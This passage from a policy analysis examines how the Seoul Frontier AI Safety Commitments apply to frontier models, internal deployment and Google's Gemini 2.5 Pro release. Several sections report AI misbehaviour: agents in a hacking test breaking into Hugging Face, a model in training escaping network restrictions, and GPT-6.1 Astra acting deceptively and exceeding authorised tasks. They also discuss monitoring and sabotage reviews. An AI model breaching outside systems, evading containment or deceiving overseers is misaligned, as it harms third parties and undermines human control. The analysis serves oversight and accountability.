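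The newer document's capability levels have hardly changed from the Preparedness Framework's, although its monetary figure for severe harm is at least a hundred times lower. The second of its three CBRN tiers repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold for biology almost word for word, and the third repeats the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore measures this danger in much the same way once a model is covered by either framework. Manipulation is a more substantial addition, since the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion. Even so, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

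The newer document also refers to a narrower class of models. OpenAI defines systemic risk as arising from "our most advanced frontier models", and it promises to consider every six months whether to update its reports on "our most capable frontier models". These phrases compare OpenAI's models with one another, so an older model could still meet the legal definition, and be covered, after it is no longer among the company's most capable.

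Neither of OpenAI's definitions is the Seoul definition. The scope clause of the Preparedness Framework doesn't cite it, and the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention the Seoul Commitments. Its only reference to voluntary commitments is in the passage on incidents, where OpenAI says it will consider whether "any voluntary commitments" make it advisable to tell outsiders. The Preparedness Framework is better evidence of how OpenAI understands its Seoul promises. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, as the Seoul promises do.

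If OpenAI says that a model is "not covered" and means that it is outside the Frontier Governance Framework, the statement concerns only two statutes. The model might still match its best competitors, which would make it frontier AI as the Seoul commitments define it.

Anthropic divided its rules in this way before OpenAI did, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive.

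### Tests for future models

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that METR and SaferAI examined. Version 3 came out in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July. The rewritten policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risk and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy its models.

Anthropic has used an existing model as the yardstick for one kind of report. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports, which cover the danger of a model working against the people in charge of it, for all future frontier models "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It later published one for Claude Opus 4.6. The promise does not cover Opus 4.5 itself or a later model that merely equals it, which is the same gap CNAS found in the White House text of July 2023. The gap should matter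 less over time, because Opus 4.5 stays fixed while new models improve. In a few years a small model might clearly exceed Opus 4.5, but the promise would cover that model only if Anthropic still called it "frontier".

Anthropic also uses "highly capable", a phrase from the Seoul footnote, in a different sense. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that an independent third party must review a Risk Report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. GovAI describes "highly capable" as a very high bar, whereas the phrase excludes almost nothing in the Seoul definition. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that a Claude model was not "highly capable" under its own policy even if the model was plainly frontier AI under the Commitments.

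Magic wrote its policy mostly about models it had yet to release. In the passage METR quotes, the company promises to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models" and calls the capability levels it describes illustrative. The promise requires no finished test until Magic is about to deploy such a model, so its coverage depends on when Magic decides that a coding model is frontier. The promise also doesn't match the Seoul definition, since it would cover a model that was excellent at programming and poor at everything else, which the Commitments might not cover.

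A test that covers only future models suits a start-up, which can hardly measure dangers that its models don't yet have. It would be a poor way for a company that already sells a leading model to carry out the Seoul commitments, because it would leave out the model in use today.

### How much the wording leaves open

Most of these entry tests require a judgement of degree. OpenAI has to decide what chance is "plausible" and what increase is "substantial", and Anthropic has to decide when one model "clearly" exceeds another. Reasonable people inside a company could disagree about how to apply these words, and outsiders usually lack the test results they would need to assess the decision.

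SaferAI's study gives an idea of how common such wording is across the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, giving lower marks for discretionary phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The researchers conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

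The scores are weaker evidence about coverage than about the rest of a framework, because the study measured how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process. A company could score badly and still apply its framework to every model it makes. SaferAI assessed only the companies' written frameworks, not how well they followed them, and acknowledged that the scoring involved judgement. It also disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework, which ranked third. But the finding about vagueness also applies to entry tests. If nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise about a covered model, it will be at least as hard to check a private decision that a model was not covered.

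xAI's case shows what a number can do. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capability. With the draft figures, an outsider could make that comparison. The final text gives less to compare with, although METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds and notes its emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. In the sentence METR quotes, xAI describes these as measures that it "may utilize".

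### Signatories without a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework in December 2025, which leaves eight without one. Stelling and colleagues name six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Going by METR's list, the other two are IBM and Samsung Electronics.

SaferAI's researchers write that the six had not published frameworks "despite their commitments", which assumes that each was required to publish one. A company could object that it had no frontier model, and so had nothing to assess or hold back. On this argument, it would have to publish a framework only once its models caught up with the leading ones.

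The objection has some force against the promises to test particular models, but much less against the promise to publish a framework. The signatories agreed to publish by the summit in France and did not make this conditional on already having a frontier model. Thresholds are also meant to be set before a model reaches them, so a company that waited until it had a frontier model would be setting them too late. Other signatories were evidently willing to publish early. Magic wrote a policy for frontier coding models it had yet to deploy, and NVIDIA published an assessment although its main business is chips. If the eight companies had neither a covered model nor a duty to prepare for one, it is hard to see what they promised in Seoul.

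A company that hasn't published a framework may think its models are too weak to count as frontier. It may also accept that they count but be late in publishing, or have rules it prefers to keep private. The missing framework therefore doesn't show how the company classifies its models. OpenAI, by contrast, said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and critics could compare that claim with the model's results.

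A missing framework also doesn't mean that a company's models are weak. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only just outside an eight-point margin on Epoch's index in June 2026. On the broad reading, Zhipu could have a covered model with no published rules for assessing it. The list of signatories is an equally poor guide to who is developing advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues point out that Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Commitments nor published frameworks, so the Commitments do not apply to them, however good their models become.

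## At which stages of a model's life do the Commitments apply?

A frontier model can spend months in training and in use by employees before a customer sees it, so a company needs to know when its duties begin. Promise I is the main one that covers timing. In AGORA's copy of the text, the signatories undertake to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". After the word "including", they list the time before a model's deployment and, "as appropriate", the time before and during its training.

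The words "as appropriate" qualify only the part about training. A signatory therefore breaks promise I if it deploys a frontier model without first assessing it, but if it trains one without assessing it, it can reply that it did not think an assessment appropriate. Other parts of the text support this reading. Signatories should, "as appropriate", consider outside evaluations and take advice on thresholds from their home governments, and in both places the phrase seems to let a company decide not to do so at all. This counts against a stricter reading, on which a company may choose how to assess a model in training but not whether to.

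Promises II and IV reduce the freedom that companies have under promise I to choose when to test. Under promise II, companies check whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to one, with no limit to a particular stage. Under promise IV, they set out processes to "further develop and deploy" a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. A company that tests only after training cannot do this, because the development it promised to make conditional has already happened. So a signatory with reason to think that a model might reach a threshold during training arguably has to check before training ends.

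No promise names the period after deployment, but it is fairly safe to infer that the Commitments cover it. In promise I, "including" introduces examples, so the lifecycle is wider than the periods listed. Promise V also calls for processes to monitor whether safeguards are adequate, and to add more so that risks "remain" below the thresholds, and many safeguards against misuse don't face real attackers until after release. But the signatories could easily have stated this explicitly, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework, which says that risk assessment may take place "during development and after deployment". The signatories also set no interval for later checks and used "should" in this part of promise V, so a company has a good deal of freedom over how often to check. With an open-weight model, it may be able to monitor very little, because the copies run on other people's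 machines.

| Stage | What reaches it | Firm or discretionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Promise I, "as appropriate"; promise IV, if no safeguard could keep the risk tolerable | Assessment is discretionary; the promise not to develop an intolerable model is firm |
| During training | Promise I, "as appropriate"; II, on closeness to a threshold; III, on security for unreleased weights; IV, on further development | Assessment under I is discretionary; II and IV are firm but set no dates for tests |
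| Internal use | I to IV, though none of them mentions it | Assessment beforehand is firm if internal use is deployment; if not, as during training |
| Limited access | I to IV, and the best practice on public reporting | Assessment beforehand is firm if the access amounts to deployment |
| Public release | I to IV, and the best practice on public reporting | Firm |
| After release | I, through "across the AI lifecycle"; II; V | Inferred, with no set frequency |

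### What counts as deploying a model?

The rows on internal use and limited access depend on the word "deploy", which the signatories left undefined. A company has certainly deployed a model if it puts it into a public app, but not if a researcher briefly runs a half-trained copy to look for faults. It is harder to say whether a company has deployed a finished or nearly finished model that employees use for their own work, perhaps for months, before anyone outside the company can.

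The structure of the text gives some support for counting a company's internal use of its model as deployment. Outcome 1 concerns companies "developing and deploying" their models, and the two terms together seem meant to cover everything a company does with a model. An engineer who uses a finished model to repair the company's payroll software is not developing that model. If she is not deploying it either, the Commitments leave out use that falls between development and release.

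Developers also use "deployment" to include internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Safety overview*, published when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, mentions the steps taken to secure OpenAI's "internal development and deployment" of the model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, explains that once a model is in internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can connect it to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A model with that much access could do serious damage even if it had no customers. Governments regulate how laboratories handle dangerous pathogens whether or not those pathogens reach the market, and the same reasoning applies to models used internally.

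On the other hand, OpenAI usually adds "internally" when it means internal use, which suggests that "deployment" on its own means something else. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies, is good evidence of this usage. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked companies whether outside "pre-deployment" safety tests had come before or after "broad internal deployment". The question makes sense only if "deployment" on its own means deployment to outsiders. One company answered that outsiders had finished their tests after broad internal deployment. Another said that all its external evaluations for situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), scheming and offensive hacking had come before it.

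The company that answered "after" did not necessarily break promise I, even if internal use counts as deployment, because its own staff could have assessed the model before that use began. The signatories promised to assess models before deploying them, but they have to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

Counting every internal run as deployment would also make promise I impossible to keep, because a company has to run a model to assess it before deployment. This is a good reason to exclude testing, but not other internal use. It is sensible to distinguish employees who run a model to find out what it does from employees who rely on it to get other work done.

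Broad internal use for ordinary work probably should count as deployment. This reading fits the purpose of the Commitments and closes what would otherwise be a strange gap. But common usage supports a company that takes deployment to mean external release, and even the lawmakers who accused Google of a breach asked it to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, counting internal use makes the assessment due three months earlier.

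### Access for selected partners

Access for outsiders is easier to classify. The users do not work for the developer, which has less control over what they do with the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard against malicious users, alongside refusals and monitoring. A deployment may be safe because the people given access will not misuse the model. OpenAI therefore treats a restricted release as a deployment with an extra protection.

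A developer still needs to assess a model released only to a few companies, though the assessment may find far less risk in a release to ten trusted companies than in one to ten million strangers. In Promise I, companies agree to consider the context in which they deploy a model, and in the footnote on thresholds the signatories list "deployment contexts" among the factors that can define a threshold.

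The signatories expected independent evaluators and governments to take part in assessments, which they can hardly do without access to the model. A company that gives a model to a government institute for testing is still carrying out its assessment, so it cannot be required to have finished that assessment beforehand. This applies only when the outsiders are examining the model for its developer rather than using it for their own purposes.

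In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If those organisations used it in their own work, Anthropic had deployed it, and so had a firm duty to assess its risks before any of them got access, rather than before a later public launch. The best practice on public reporting also applied, because the signatories did not set a minimum number of users. Promise VII lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, but this exception covers only transparency about promises I to VI, which do not include public reporting of capabilities.

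GPT-6 Astra shows how the two sorts of access can mix. Shortly before its release, OpenAI said that advanced cybersecurity work with Astra would at first be open only to a group of testers, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend it to more people who defend computer systems. Anyone who protected a real network with Astra was using it, even if they were called testers, and OpenAI had planned both stages as part of a release.

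### Internal use in OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI offers its Preparedness Framework as evidence that it is keeping its Seoul promises. In an update before the Paris summit on its progress with voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) opened the part on managing frontier risk with it. The version in force since April 2025 applies to some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but the protections they need depend on the danger and on how far it has developed:

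- A model that reaches the High level in biology needs safeguards against misuse only before *external* deployment.
- One that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment".
- One that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only security controls, such as protection of its weights.
- One that reaches Critical in any of the three fields needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it.

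For a Critical model, OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. This is a concrete version of promise IV's clause on further development, and it does not depend on deployment.

Below the Critical threshold, OpenAI keeps much of the discretion that promise I allows. It uses its own forecasts to decide when testing during training is appropriate. If they suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before external deployment, OpenAI will choose a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through development, to put through the framework. OpenAI also did not define "large-scale", so it is unclear how many employees or running copies would trigger the extra safeguards for cybersecurity.

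Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may approve a model "for continued development and internal use", as well as for deployment, if the remaining risk is acceptable. This separates internal use from deployment, but in the Preparedness Framework OpenAI writes of agents "deployed only internally". One company has therefore used deployment both to exclude and to include internal use, so it is hard to claim that all twenty signatories had either meaning in mind.

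### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI has said the model was not Astra.

If the model was frontier AI, as seems likely, OpenAI probably did not yet have to meet the firm duty in promise I. It had not released the model, and under the distinction suggested above, a test is not a deployment. But if employees were already using the model widely for their own work, OpenAI might already have had to meet that duty.

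Other duties already applied when the harm happened. OpenAI was assessing the model at the time, because the agents were taking an evaluation of the kind that promises I and II call for. Promise I also requires companies to consider the context in which they develop a model, and a test in which agents attack computers is an important part of that context. Promise III concerns safeguards. The signatories' example of a security measure is protection for unreleased weights, which mainly prevents theft, but they introduced it with "such as", and controls that keep a model from getting out would fit just as well.

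OpenAI's rules did not fit this case well. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* puts the number of agents in the hundreds. If the model was at the High level in cybersecurity, someone would have had to decide whether a test on that scale was a "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI has also said, based on tests done afterwards, that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the breach. Customers would therefore have received the model with better protection against this danger than OpenAI had during the test.

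The incident is strong evidence against having the serious duties start at external release, since it harmed an outside company before any release. But it doesn't change what "deploy" means. Even if internal use counts as deployment, a model being tested falls under the discretionary part of promise I and under promises II to IV.

A second incident happened even earlier in a model's life, before any kind of deployment. According to IT之家, a research model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days.

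### Astra before its release

OpenAI had to act on a possible dangerous capability in Astra while the model was still unreleased. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

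On 18 August OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level.

Two of the Seoul promises clearly applied throughout August. Promise II covers how close a model is to a threshold, and a company that "cannot rule out" a breach is close. Promise IV makes further development depend on the remaining risk. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and promise IV did not require it to if OpenAI judged that the new controls kept the risk below the threshold. The firm duty to assess before deploying also applied, but promises II and IV would have required these steps even if OpenAI had never planned to sell the model.

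### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor when OpenAI tested it, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

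OpenAI did not release the model, so the model never reached the stage at which the public could expect a system card. The best practice on public reporting has no deadline, so on a literal reading it might apply to an unreleased model. But it includes reporting "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is of little help when outsiders cannot use the model. The firm duty of prior assessment may already have applied, depending on how OpenAI's staff were using the model. Jain's remark about a particularly high bar for release suggests that OpenAI might accept a model for internal use that it would not give to customers.

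The decision appears consistent with promise IV, but it may have gone further than the promise requires. Signatories must hold a model back when its risks would exceed their thresholds. OpenAI cited concerns about honesty and staying within instructions, and did not claim that the model had crossed a threshold with inadequate safeguards. A company can shelve a frontier model for many reasons that the promises don't require, including commercial ones.

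The duties also continue after a company shelves a release. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI meant to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. That is further development, so promises II and IV continued to apply. If the model shared Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development also continued to apply. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions system cards that the company has since published for GPT-6.2. How much of an earlier assessment can carry over to a later version is a separate question.

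### Assessment during training since September 2026

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A signatory that adopted this rule would give up the discretion that "as appropriate" allows. However, OpenAI presented the proposal as a set of early guidelines and said it was still building towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

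In November OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine these earlier stages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo, for example, will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions while staff were using them.

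Thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers the assessors' access much too narrow. They cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and Transluce may not publish its results on models that exist only inside the company. These limits would not breach the Commitments, because promises I and VIII largely let each company decide how much outsiders take part.

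## Was Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro covered?

The Commitments leave companies the most discretion over models that only their own staff can use. Google had less discretion over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public in March 2025, labelled "experimental" and without a model card. The model was almost certainly frontier AI and the release was almost certainly a deployment, so Google had a firm duty under promise I to assess the risks before releasing it. It is much less clear whether Google also had to publish a report by a particular date, because the signatories never set a deadline.

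### From the release to the open letter

Google DeepMind announced the model on 25 March. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) described it as "an experimental version". Google made it available immediately in AI Studio, its site for developers, and to subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of its chatbot app. By 29 March, Google had opened it to free users too. The company wrote on X that it wanted "to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", as quoted in Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*. Free users had tighter usage limits, according to Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*.

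Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out within days that Google's announcement did not mention safety. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. According to TIME's summary of her explanation, Google uses such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before a production launch. Google would publish a card at that launch, describing safety tests it had already run. By mid-April Google was also charging developers for the model through a paid "public preview" with higher usage limits, which it announced in *Start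 building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The experimental version remained free.

Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has eight pages including the cover, which matches TIME's count, but Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, give its length as six. Google listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the evaluations it had done, but gave no results from them and promised a separate report "soon". It did not mention any outside testers.

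On 28 April Google replaced this card with a 17-page version that contained the missing results and mentioned unnamed "third party external testers". A longer technical report followed in late June. Nolan says this report came months after the full version of the model, but that seems to be a mistake, because 9to5Google reported that the stable version also launched in June.

The open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, came out on 29 August. According to press reports, 60 parliamentarians signed it, although PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories include MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of failing to honour the Commitments and asked it to define deployment, give a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside bodies that test each model.

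Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had checked Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

The British government had already answered questions in Parliament that summer without saying whether Google had complied. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But TIME notes that by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation.

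### A frontier model by Google's own account

Google could hardly have denied that Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the frontier. Kavukcuoglu called it "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks" and said it had debuted in first place on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The model also clearly meets the breadth requirement, since it can work with text, audio, images, video and code.

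In the first card, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with five rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Gemini scored 18.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the best rival scored 14.0. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 84.0 per cent on a single attempt, and the best rival scored 80.2. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it 70.3 to 63.8 on a test of software engineering, and GPT-4.5 beat it 62.5 to 52.9 on a test of factual recall. If a frontier model had to match the leaders in every capability, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor any of the five rivals would qualify. Judged overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro qualifies even on the narrow reading.

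Google chose these tests itself and took most of the rivals' scores from their developers. That would matter if a model had to be the best in the world to count as frontier, but it only has to match the most advanced ones. Google also evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, which it describes as a way of evaluating "Google's frontier models". In its August reply to the parliamentarians, Google claimed to have kept the Commitments rather than arguing that they didn't apply.

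The timing of the first card bears on the earlier question of whether a model stays covered after rivals overtake it. The card appeared on 16 April, the day OpenAI released o3. Google added o3 to the comparison in a later edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than o3 on five of the seven tests with scores for both models. If a model counted as frontier only until a better one came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro might have stopped being covered on the day Google first reported on it. Any company could then avoid a duty to report by waiting a few weeks. This is a strong reason to settle coverage on the day of release.

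### Was the release a deployment?

Google's best argument is that the March release was a trial. The company was collecting feedback and expected to change the model, and it released new versions on 6 May and in June.

Doshi's word "limited" is harder to defend. TIME puts the number of free users at hundreds of millions, and Google wrote in *The latest AI news we announced in March* that it had made the model "available to all Gemini users". The limits restricted how much each person could use the model, not who could use it. Subscribers were also paying for a service that included the model from the first day, so it would be odd to say that Google had not yet deployed it.

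The labels also had little to do with the state of the model, as Google twice gave it a more finished-sounding name without changing it. The first card is for Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview", but Google ran its benchmarks on "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25", the experimental version of 25 March. In the May edition, Google explained that it now called this same model "Experimental" instead of "Preview". When Google removed the preview label in June, it told users there were "no changes" from the last preview version, 9to5Google reports.

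The signatories made no exception for provisional releases. If the label "experimental" exempted a release, a company could postpone its duties indefinitely by calling every release experimental. A small trial, such as one limited to selected partners, may carry less risk than a general launch, but the company still has to assess it beforehand.

### The letter's definition of deployment

The parliamentarians proposed a rule: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed." PauseAI (2025) had made the same demand when it called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters for 30 June. The rule's main advantage is that outsiders can check whether the public can use a model, whereas only the developer knows whether it considers the model finished.

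Developers have good reasons to release a model provisionally. Users find faults that testers miss, and a developer that hears about them early can fix them before businesses depend on the model. A full safety report also takes time to write, and Google replaced the March version after six weeks. If a company had to publish such a report with every version, it might rush its evaluations or pull safety staff from more useful work.

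These are reasons to publish a shorter report at first, or to give the model to fewer people at first, but they do not show that a model in general use has not been deployed. Google could have kept most of the benefits of a trial by publishing its short card on 25 March and the longer one later, especially as it said it had already done the tests. Google was also willing to delay a release for safety work when it thought this necessary. *Gemini 2.5*, a Google update from May 2025, says the company was taking extra time to evaluate the safety of Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro.

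Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who supported the letter, compared Google to a car maker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google says it tested the model before releasing it. A closer comparison is a car maker that says it has tested the brakes but won't publish the results until the final version goes on sale.

The rule works well as a sufficient condition for deployment, but it would be too narrow as a complete definition. Google could argue that it had no obligations when it gave a model to selected partners or its own staff. The rule also doesn't determine when a report is due, which is why they asked separately for a timetable.

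### Did Google assess the risks first?

Promise I, the firmest duty that applied on 25 March, was to assess risks. The parliamentarians summarised it as a promise to conduct "safety tests" before deploying a model, which is a little narrower, since a company can base a risk assessment partly on other evidence, such as the results of an earlier model.

Google's statement of 2 April is evidence that it assessed the model. The spokesperson said the tests before release included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Assurance evaluations are checks by Google staff outside the team that built the model, and Google uses them to decide whether to release it. In the first model card, Google also wrote that it had carried out evaluations and red-teaming "prior to release". It dropped those words from the equivalent sentence in the May edition, though this may have been ordinary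 editing.

The statement doesn't settle whether Google had tested for the most dangerous capabilities by then. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the thin first card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing". Kahn and Nolan report that he also allowed that Google might have finished the tests and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users.

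Google's own account in the May edition is the best evidence, but it is ambiguous. Google's framework sets *critical capability levels* (CCLs), at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Each CCL has an *alert threshold* well below it as an early warning. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before its next regular round of tests will not reach the CCL. On this basis, Google wrote that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach CCLs".

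Google then reported tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The model reached no critical level, but it crossed the alert threshold for one, which concerns cutting the cost of a major cyberattack by at least 90%. It solved 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard problems in a new set of hacking challenges. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on protections.

Google did not date these tests, so it may have run them before or after 25 March. If it ran them after, its assessment of the gravest risks at release was based on a weaker model. The signatories did not forbid that, but it is a weak basis for releasing a model that Kavukcuoglu described as "a big leap over 2.0" in coding. An inference from an old model to a new one is least reliable when the new one is much better. Google correctly predicted that the model would not reach a critical level, but it should have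 wanted to know about the early warning on hacking before release.

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of promise I, by publishing late and leaving external testing out of the first model card. The critics do not claim to have proved a breach, which is sensible because a company can assess a model properly and still publish its findings late.

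Google's admission about the AI Security Institute is more damaging, but it doesn't prove a breach either. The institute's results cannot have influenced the decision to release the model in March. But promise I leaves the use of outside evaluations to each company's discretion, and Britain is not Google's home government. Google also didn't tell TIME when the other outside testers received the model, so they may have had it earlier. Google's claim that the institute's checks are part of its "development process" is accurate only if development continued after hundreds of millions of people could use the model. In a sense it did, since two more versions followed, and the institute's findings may have affected those.

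### Did Google explain the role of outsiders?

PauseAI's strongest accusation is that Google "explicitly violated" promise VIII, in which companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. It says Google did so by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Nolan and Kahn confirm that Google's statement to Fortune did not address whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

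Because promise VIII includes the words "if at all", Google could have kept it in April with one sentence, whatever the answer was, so its silence is hard to excuse.

Google has two possible defences. The signatories promised to explain the involvement of outsiders in "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", which could mean the company's general process and not the testing of each model. If so, a page describing how Google usually uses external testers might be enough. The signatories also set no deadline, and Google eventually told TIME, in August, that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

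The first defence is a reasonable reading of the text, but it would make the promise much less useful. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, so people who relied on a general description might have assumed that it had also done so with this one before release. They could not check this from the longer card, because "third party external testers" might or might not include a government institute. PauseAI's case under promise VIII is therefore fairly strong for the five months before Google named its testers, though "explicitly" is stronger than the wording supports.

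### When was a report due?

The critics' other main complaint is that Google published too late. They rely mostly on the listed best practice that companies "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The table shows when Google first made each kind of information public, according to its cards and the press reports.

| Information | First made public | Days after release |
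|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 25 March, in the announcement | 0 |
| Known limitations and suitable uses | 16 April, in the first card | 22 |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | 28 April, in the longer card | 34 |
| That outsiders had tested the model | 28 April, in the longer card | 34 |
| Which outsiders, including the AI Security Institute | 29 August, in TIME | 157 |

On the first day, Google therefore did part of what this item describes by reporting what the model could do, and it reported the limitations three weeks later. The item doesn't mention safety test results, which the critics most wanted to see. Promise VII comes closer to covering them because it calls for public transparency about how a company assesses risk, but it has exceptions and sets no date.

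When the letter came out, one commenter in an online discussion objected that Google hadn't necessarily broken a commitment, because the companies had promised to report but not to do so by the time of public deployment. The commenter also thought launch day was a poor focus because most of the risk comes from models used inside companies. Meta and xAI, in the commenter's view, were far worse at publishing results.

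Others replied that people naturally take a promise to inform the public to mean informing it in time to be useful, and that a company that wanted two months after each launch could have said so when it signed. Another reply was that the delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly beforehand. After someone pointed to Google's admission about the AI Security Institute, the objector conceded that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Commitments over Gemini 2.5, but added that these particular commitments were perhaps not worth caring much about. This concession was about compliance overall and did not identify a deadline in the Commitments.

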